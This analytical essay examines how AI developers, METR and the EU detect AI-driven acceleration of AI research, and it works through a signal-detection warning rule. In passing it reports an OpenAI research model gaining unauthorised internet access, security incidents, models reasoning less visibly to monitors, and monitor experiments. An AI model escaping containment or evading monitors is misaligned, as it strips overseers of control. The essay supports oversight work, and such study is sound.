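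In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that rough measures of analysts' accuracy are far better than none, although judging analysts by results has drawbacks. An analyst can reason well and be unlucky. Managers may also game the scores by adding easy questions, much as managers at the food company Heinz once shifted the timing of shipments to earn bonuses for steady growth. But rules about good reasoning can fail too, by becoming empty rituals.

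American agencies have mostly relied on rules for analysis rather than scoring its accuracy. Their 2007 standards covered sourcing, uncertainty, alternative explanations and logic, and listed accuracy last, with a caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish. A 2015 revision attached percentage ranges to words such as "likely", which makes scoring easier but does not require it. Outside the IARPA tournament, scoring remained rare. After the Iraq failure, the National Intelligence Council began requiring agencies to check the reliability of the sources they contribute to an estimate. If such checks caught another fabricator like Curveball, they would improve sensitivity, which a change of threshold does not.

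Training, like blame, can overcorrect. Courses that warn analysts only about overconfidence may make them hedge everything, and constant warnings about jumping to conclusions may make them reluctant to reach any. The right correction depends on whether analysts are overconfident or underconfident, and by how much. Advice to be less certain would have helped the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey but made the underconfident Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

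## Alarms that exist for major changes in AI

Unlike the agencies that misjudged Iraq, which could study earlier weapons programmes, AI companies, outside evaluators and the European Union are trying to warn of changes that nobody has seen before. Their main concern is the point at which AI does so much of the work of developing its successors that progress speeds up sharply. Their alarms are still detectors, because each has an event to look for, evidence, a criterion, someone who decides, and a response.

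### What sets each alarm off

AI developers publish safety frameworks, voluntary policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

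OpenAI set a higher bar in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model would reach the most serious level of self-improvement if it met either of two criteria. OpenAI's leading indicator was a superhuman research agent, and its lagging indicator was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 added an earlier alert, which goes off if a model might cross a serious threshold before the next round of tests.

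The main official alarm is the "qualified alert" in Article 90 of the EU's AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can send one to the European Commission's AI Office if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must report this within two weeks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only to build the next one.

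The table adds an outside evaluator's assessment of Anthropic and a pause at OpenAI, both from the autumn of 2026.

| Alarm | Event | Evidence | Criterion | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | AI speeds up AI progress | Benchmarks, internal research data | Double the earlier pace, observed or expected | The company | Risk reports, tighter security and monitoring, sometimes outside review |
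| OpenAI's 2025 framework, top level | AI improves itself | Model tests, pace of progress | Superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace | The company | Halt to development |
| OpenAI's pause | A model gets past its containment | A known breach | One breach was enough | The company | Training stopped for 11 days |
| METR's assessment | AI speeds up progress at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal data, interviews | None fixed in advance | The evaluator | A public report |
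| EU qualified alert | A model poses a risk across the EU | Whatever the panel can obtain | Reason to suspect | Independent experts | The Commission may demand documents, test the model or restrict it |

The EU's alert comes closest to the policy implied by the cost formula. Its criterion is low, and the first response, a request for documents, imposes little burden.

### Anthropic's threshold before November

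"Double the pace" in Anthropic's policy means making as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. If a normal year made training nine times as effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times as effective. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

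Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and publish risk reports. It also lists stricter measures that the whole industry should take, but does not commit to following them alone.

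Outside evaluators doubted the alarm well before it went off. The best known is METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and coarse, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

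In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

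A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's announcement on 10 November came almost four months late, which at double the pace is nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

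### METR's November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October, in which METR's staff examined data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

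The published part of the case is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more a year earlier.

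These numbers alone don't show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. The ratio could be too high, because METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period, while the policy specifies the fastest sustained pace. It could also be too low if AI was already slightly speeding up research before October 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence involved, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic's explanation is believable, but evidence that better explains how AI is speeding up research is also more useful to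 competitors, so the public tends to get the weaker evidence.

METR's result is more persuasive because its evaluators changed their minds after looking at the data, rather than finding what they were looking for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

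### "Observed" and "expected"

Anthropic announced its determination in the prospectus for its planned public share offering. In an earlier amendment, it had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", though it had not yet observed enough in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Both judgments can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

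Four days earlier, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had gone further, concluding from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The phrase "observe or expect" covers two alarms with different error rates. Suppose the pace of progress is now either 2.5 times the old rate (the signal) or 1.5 times (the noise). An alarm based on observation goes off when the measured pace exceeds twice the old rate. This alarm is very accurate if the only error is the one in METR's confidence interval, treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. But the spread between METR's alternative analyses suggests that the real error is larger, so the second row of the table uses twice that error.

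An alarm based on expectation is triggered by a forecast of the pace some months ahead. The forecast adds its own error, which here is as large as the doubled measurement error.

| Alarm goes off when | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pace exceeds 2, METR's interval | 92% | 4% |
| Measured pace exceeds 2, double the error | 76% | 18% |
| Doubling is more likely than not, by forecast | 69% | 26% |
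| Doubling has at least a 25% chance, by forecast | 88% | 51% |

The forecasts are less accurate than measurements but give earlier warning. Measuring a doubling requires data from several models, and by then the company has been moving at the new pace for months. Whether the extra notice is worth the extra errors depends on how people use the time, as in the example of waiting a month for better evidence.

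The last two rows show why "expect" needs a stated probability. They use the same forecast and differ only in how probable the doubling must be, and the false alarm rate nearly doubles between them. Anthropic's threshold does not specify this probability. It also sets no deadline for an expected doubling, so nobody will ever be able to call the alarm of 10 November false. A forecast like "at least 60% likely by June 2027" would pass the clairvoyance test much more easily if Anthropic also named the measure.

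In practice, the two criteria joined by "or" work as one. A company that has observed a doubling will nearly always expect it to continue, so the expectation alarm should go off before the observation alarm or at the same time. Observing the doubling is still useful for checking the forecast.

The distinction may also affect how Anthropic must respond. Under the policy, the company must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that the company concludes has crossed the automated research threshold. On a literal reading of the policy, a determination about future models doesn't make any present model highly capable. The alarm could therefore have gone off without requiring a review.

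### Stopping work or writing a report

OpenAI's alarm in September led to a much more expensive response. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs with no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An earlier pause, announced in August, covered some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks.

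Eleven days without frontier training is a serious setback for a company in a race, so the cost formula requires strong evidence for such a pause. OpenAI had strong evidence because engineers could confirm the breach, whereas they have to infer that research is accelerating. The pause also had a clear purpose, to repair the containment, and a natural end. A pause in response to faster research would have neither, because nobody knows what would make the acceleration safe.

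Under the formula, the criterion should be much lower for an alarm that triggers only a report. A false alarm wastes some staff time and causes some embarrassment, so a company should publish its estimate when the pace reaches 1.3 or 1.5 times the old one instead of waiting for 2. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses may make sense. According to Mowshowitz, its documentation for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in late September. That figure would have been a sensible first step on a graded scale.

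But a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and little has followed from Anthropic's reports so far. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration and would keep one powerful model internal, but was not slowing development broadly. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as a statement that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research. On that reading, the company plans to bring about the same change that the alarm is meant to detect.

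### How good the evidence is

The alarm for automated research draws on many indicators, including benchmark scores, lines of code, staff estimates and outside assessments, but several of them share a cause. Each new internal model raises the benchmark index, writes more code and raises staff estimates in the same month. All three would rise even if models were improving only at tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, while the harder parts of research went no faster. Similarly, a military exercise can produce several signs of an invasion at once.

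Anthropic, for example, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. In July, METR (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. The estimate is too high if AI uses more lines to do the same work.

Staff estimates have a similar weakness. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. When it introduced a survey on AI use in May, METR (2026) had explained that measures of speed can be inflated when people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but weren't worth doing before.

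Cotra finds the figure more plausible. To double overall progress with no extra computing power, better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding them, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten, close to the polls' 12. But the calculation assumes the doubling, so it can't be independent evidence for it. It shows only that the polls and METR's estimate are compatible under assumptions Cotra calls very uncertain.

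A staff that wanted a separate indicator would look for one that wouldn't change if the innocent explanation were true. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance might be one, since it doesn't depend on how much code anyone writes. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but they were among the redacted items.

Nearly all these channels depend on the developer. Outsiders can test released models, but Mowshowitz observes that one could argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Adding internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument untenable. METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR therefore provides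 a second, more sceptical reading of the company's evidence, but if the records are wrong, both METR and Anthropic will reach wrong conclusions.

The terms of access also vary. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. If an evaluator can disclose that material was redacted, readers can at least see where the gaps are.

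Incident counts also depend on disclosure. After Anthropic reported three security incidents among 141,006 runs it had reviewed, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a letter asking which models, period and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether there had been other incidents. Without those answers, readers can't tell which runs the rate of three in 141,006 describes.

Some indicators are getting weaker as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that further gains no longer show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Saturated tests mainly produce misses, because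 scores stay flat even when capabilities accelerate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives monitors less to read and makes a month without alerts less reassuring than it was a year ago.

Developers can also move the criterion. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that can substitute for scarce experts. The August report says that the company's models may give relevant actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may be better, but after a criterion has been raised, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence about whether the danger has grown.

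### Precaution without a track record

The alarm for automated AI research has no measured hit rate because the event has never happened before. Anthropic could estimate a false alarm rate by applying its rule to the years before AI contributed much and counting how often a lucky run of models would have looked like a doubling. Even if there were no false alarms in ten independent model generations, that would show only that the rate was below about 26%. The definition of the threshold doesn't include this test or specify how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

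METR (2026) reports accuracy for a narrower kind of alarm, in experiments where one AI model watched another and flagged it for pursuing a task other than the one assigned. Accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the model it watched. Researchers can plant as many such cases as they like, but they cannot do the same with changes in the pace of the whole field.

Supporters of precautionary thresholds can argue that waiting for measured accuracy means waiting until after the event. If automated research could move from useful to uncontrollable within months, a miss would be far worse than an unnecessary security project. An early threshold can also be useful without being accurate. An older version of Anthropic's policy used a checkpoint of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do a wide range of them was presumably far from automating research,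 so the company could rule out the serious threshold with an easy test. Such a checkpoint has a very high false alarm rate by design, and it is useful only until models pass it.

Critics can object that an alarm with unknown error rates gives its owner too much freedom. The company picks the evidence, interprets the wording and decides when the line has been crossed, while its investors and regulators watch. When the alarm is silent, outsiders can't tell whether the situation is safe or the company has set a high criterion. Anthropic's risk reports go to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company and can demand an outside review. The trust had not demanded one when The Next Web reported on the August document.

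Another objection concerns responses that demand a lot of a developer, such as a pause. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This was the main reason it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and that the earlier versions looked more binding than they were.

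This argument is strong against an automatic pause based on one noisy index, but weak against responses that sacrifice little. For example, publishing the estimated pace every quarter, with its error and a dated forecast, would give competitors little, since METR has already published a figure of 1.9. It would also start the record of right and wrong forecasts that these alarms lack.

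## A worked warning rule for automated AI research

To start such a record, someone has to write down a rule before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a government sets up an office to warn of automated AI research, and the office holds its first annual review in January 2027. It watches for one event: within 12 months, AI does most of a leading laboratory's research without human direction. The probabilities, costs and sensitivity in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

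### An event that judges can score

"Most", "research" and "without human direction" could each mean several things. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment makes clearer what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates each on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The office could define "without human direction" as level 5 and "most" as more than half of the work, with each task weighted by the hours people spent on it in 2024, before AI did much of it.

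An office that left the level open could claim either a hit or a false alarm on the same facts. Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of it but worked fully autonomously on none. That share had been under 1% in February. If it kept rising by about 4 points a month, it would pass half by February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

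Most of the hours could also reach level 5 while people still chose every experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The office therefore adds the condition that AI must also do most of the work of generating and prioritising research ideas at level 5.

Epoch AI warns that some tasks may disappear, since AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and that future AI may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. The office freezes the task list for the year and also asks the judges for a second verdict on an updated list.

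The office appoints three outside judges who have no part in the warning, because neither the laboratory nor its model should do the judging. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, sorted them into 378 narrow categories and had Claude rate how automated each one was. If the three judges rate 400 randomly chosen tasks themselves, their estimate of the autonomous share will have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

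The judges would need access to the labs, and they may get it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Access won't end all disagreement. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The office will therefore score the year both ways if the judges' estimate falls within 5 points of half.

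### Four indicators, one score

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and argue for using them together, because each has different weaknesses. The office picks four:

- the share of research that AI leads or does alone
- the growth of a benchmark index
- how researchers spend their time, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also covers
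- how often a model picks a better next step than a researcher did

Anthropic has tested the last of these on 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures can show whether Claude is improving, but not whether it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. Another copy of Claude judged the choices, and the small sample gives the 64% a margin of error of about 8 points.

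The office leaves out staff estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the earlier survey that METR criticised.

Each indicator is measured in standard deviations above its average for years not followed by the event. If each of the four indicators has a d′ of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.26, their combined d′ is 1.5. If all four measured the same thing, the combined d′ would be only 1.

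Suppose the readings in January are 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Their average is 0.8. Dividing that by 0.67, the standard deviation of such averages in quiet years, gives a combined score of 1.2. That score is about twice as probable when the event is coming as when it isn't.

The office has to commit to this recipe before it sees the data. METR's estimate of the speed-up varied widely with the method of analysis, so an office that could choose its method afterwards could get almost any score it wanted.

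### The best criterion for three priors

With a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the office should warn above a probability of 4.8%. The score that reaches this probability depends on the prior:

| Prior | Warn if the score exceeds | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.82 | 38% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.72 | 78% | 24% | 15% |
| 30% | −0.68 | 98.5% | 75% | 36% |

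January's score of 1.2 raises a 1% prior to 2%, a 5% prior to 9%, and a 30% prior to 46%. The office should therefore stay quiet in the first case and warn in the other two. Three officials who agree about the evidence and the costs can still disagree about whether to warn if their priors differ.

With a prior of 30%, the office would warn in 82% of years, and the indicators would make little difference. If a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, the best rule has an average loss of 0.61 a year, compared with 0.70 for warning every year without looking at any evidence. With a prior of 5%, the evidence helps far more, cutting the average loss from 0.95 to 0.44. Evidence is most useful when the prior is close to the 4.8% threshold, because even a modest change in probability can then change the decision.

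A 5% limit on false alarms would look more professional. With a prior of 5%, it compares with the alternatives as follows:

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 78% | 24% | 15% | 0.44 |
| 5% limit | 44% | 5% | 32% | 0.61 |
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Never warn | 0% | 0% | no alarms | 1.00 |

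Under the limit, the office's alarms would be true twice as often, but it would miss 56% of events instead of 22%. Its average cost would be more than a third higher.

### Which input changes the decision most

Changing the inputs changes how often the office should warn:

| Inputs | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 1.5, a miss 20 times as costly | 4% of years | 26% | 82% |
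| d′ of 1, a miss 20 times as costly | 2% | 35% | 96% |
| d′ of 1.5, a miss 5 times as costly | 0.4% | 7% | 55% |

The prior matters most. Within any row, raising it from 1% to 30% takes the office from almost never warning to warning in most years. The prior has the larger effect because it varies more. The odds differ 42-fold between priors of 1% and 30%, while the two cost ratios differ only fourfold. The formula gives the prior no extra weight, since the threshold depends on the prior odds multiplied by the cost ratio. Lowering the ratio from 20 to 5 therefore has the same effect as lowering a 5% prior to 1.3%.

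With a cost ratio of 5 and a prior of 5%, the best rule has a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which equals the limit. An official who has that prior and finds the limit sensible is therefore treating a miss as only about five times as bad as a false alarm.

Weaker evidence makes the system perform worse but doesn't change the best criterion much. With a d′ of 1 and a prior of 5%, the best rule has a hit rate of 71%, a false alarm rate of 33% and an average cost of 0.60, and 10% of its alarms are true. Limiting the false alarm rate to 5% would raise the average cost to 0.79. But if the office wrongly believed that d′ was 1.5 and set its criterion accordingly, its average cost would rise by only 0.01.

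Mistakes about the prior can increase the average loss much more. If the office sets its criterion for a prior of 5% when the correct prior is 30%, its average loss is 1.46 instead of 0.61. If the correct prior is 1%, the loss is 0.28 instead of 0.16. An office that is unsure should therefore lean towards the higher prior, as long as it believes that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

### A cheap response and a costly one

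The cost ratio of 20 treats the response as a single package. Suppose the package costs one unit and prevents 21 units of damage if the event comes, so that a miss has a net cost of 20. The office can split it in two:

| Level | Response | Extra cost | Extra damage prevented | Use above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tighter security, outside evaluators on site, quarterly reviews, a plan for level 2 | 0.1 | 7 | 1.4% |
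| 2 | Limits on using the newest models for AI research | 0.9 | 14 | 6.4% |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) mentions one possible limit, a mandatory delay before a laboratory may use a new model for AI research. It also points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds for its automation measures that would trigger limits.

The scores needed for each level are:

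| Prior | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 2.03 |
| 5% | −0.11 | 0.93 |
| 30% | −1.51 | −0.47 |

January's score of 1.2 now justifies level 1 whichever prior is right. The three officials can tighten security immediately and argue only about the limits on research, which the official with the 1% prior would still oppose.

With a prior of 5%, splitting the response lowers the average loss only from 0.44 to 0.41. It also lets people who disagree about the prior agree on a first step, which is the larger benefit. Level 1 would apply in 56% of years, and keeping it in place permanently would add less than 0.03 to the average loss, so the office might as well do that. The quarterly reviews are useful because an event "within 12 months" could come in February. Each review needs a prior for the part of the 12 months that remains.

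### Estimating the inputs

The prior has to come from forecasters or reference classes, and it varies widely. The expert panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is a little under 2% a year if the chance is constant. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is about 25% a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November all the forecasters in their group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

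The office should use the August forecast as its prior rather than the November one, because Kokotajlo made the August forecast before METR reported. In November, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's estimate, which relies partly on a benchmark index like the one in the office's score. Starting from their new forecast and then adding the score would count the benchmark evidence twice.

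Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect this by default, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Anthropic says the trend could stall if chips or energy ran short, or if training failed to produce good research judgment, but thinks this is unlikely.

Past data can put only a loose bound on d′, and only on one side. Even after six years without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, a range that includes both the 5% limit and the best rule's 24%. Many of the indicators have less than six years of data. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

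The office could practice on smaller events. Each January, it could score the 378 narrow categories in Anthropic's index by how likely each is to reach level 5 within the year, then check the results in December and convert the AUC into a d′. This d′ would be a rough guide at best. The categories aren't independent, because one new model can automate dozens of them, and predicting which tasks AI will take over first is different from predicting when it will take over most of them.

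d′ will not stay fixed either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had few tasks that long. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at Anthropic's estimate of one doubling every four months, so this indicator could barely detect a change between annual reviews. When an indicator reaches its ceiling, the office should lower its assumed d′ and replace the indicator.

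The cost ratio follows from the responsible minister's threshold for acting. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of about 20, and a threshold of 17% implies a ratio of 5. The minister should state the threshold before seeing the score.

### What to record now

Later scorers will need records that nobody can reconstruct afterwards:

- **The event:** the named laboratories, the dates, the task list with its weights, and the judges.
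- **The evidence:** every indicator's raw value and the recipe for the score, including in years without an alarm. If the office changes the recipe, it should calculate both versions for at least a year.
- **The probabilities:** each forecaster's number before and after seeing the score, with the date.
- **The criterion:** the cost ratio, the threshold and the person who set them.
- **The response:** what the laboratory did after each alarm, so that scorers can recognise an event that the warning prevented.
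- **The withheld material:** a sealed copy of anything the laboratory redacts, which an outside evaluator keeps until the judges need it.

Chan and colleagues think companies can track researcher headcount, the division of computing power and capital's share of spending relatively easily. Reviewing past work to see how many errors human oversight caught takes the most effort, so a laboratory could start with the easy measures and add the review later.

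Even with complete records, the office gets only one case a year from each laboratory. Dated forecasts of smaller steps give feedback sooner. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.
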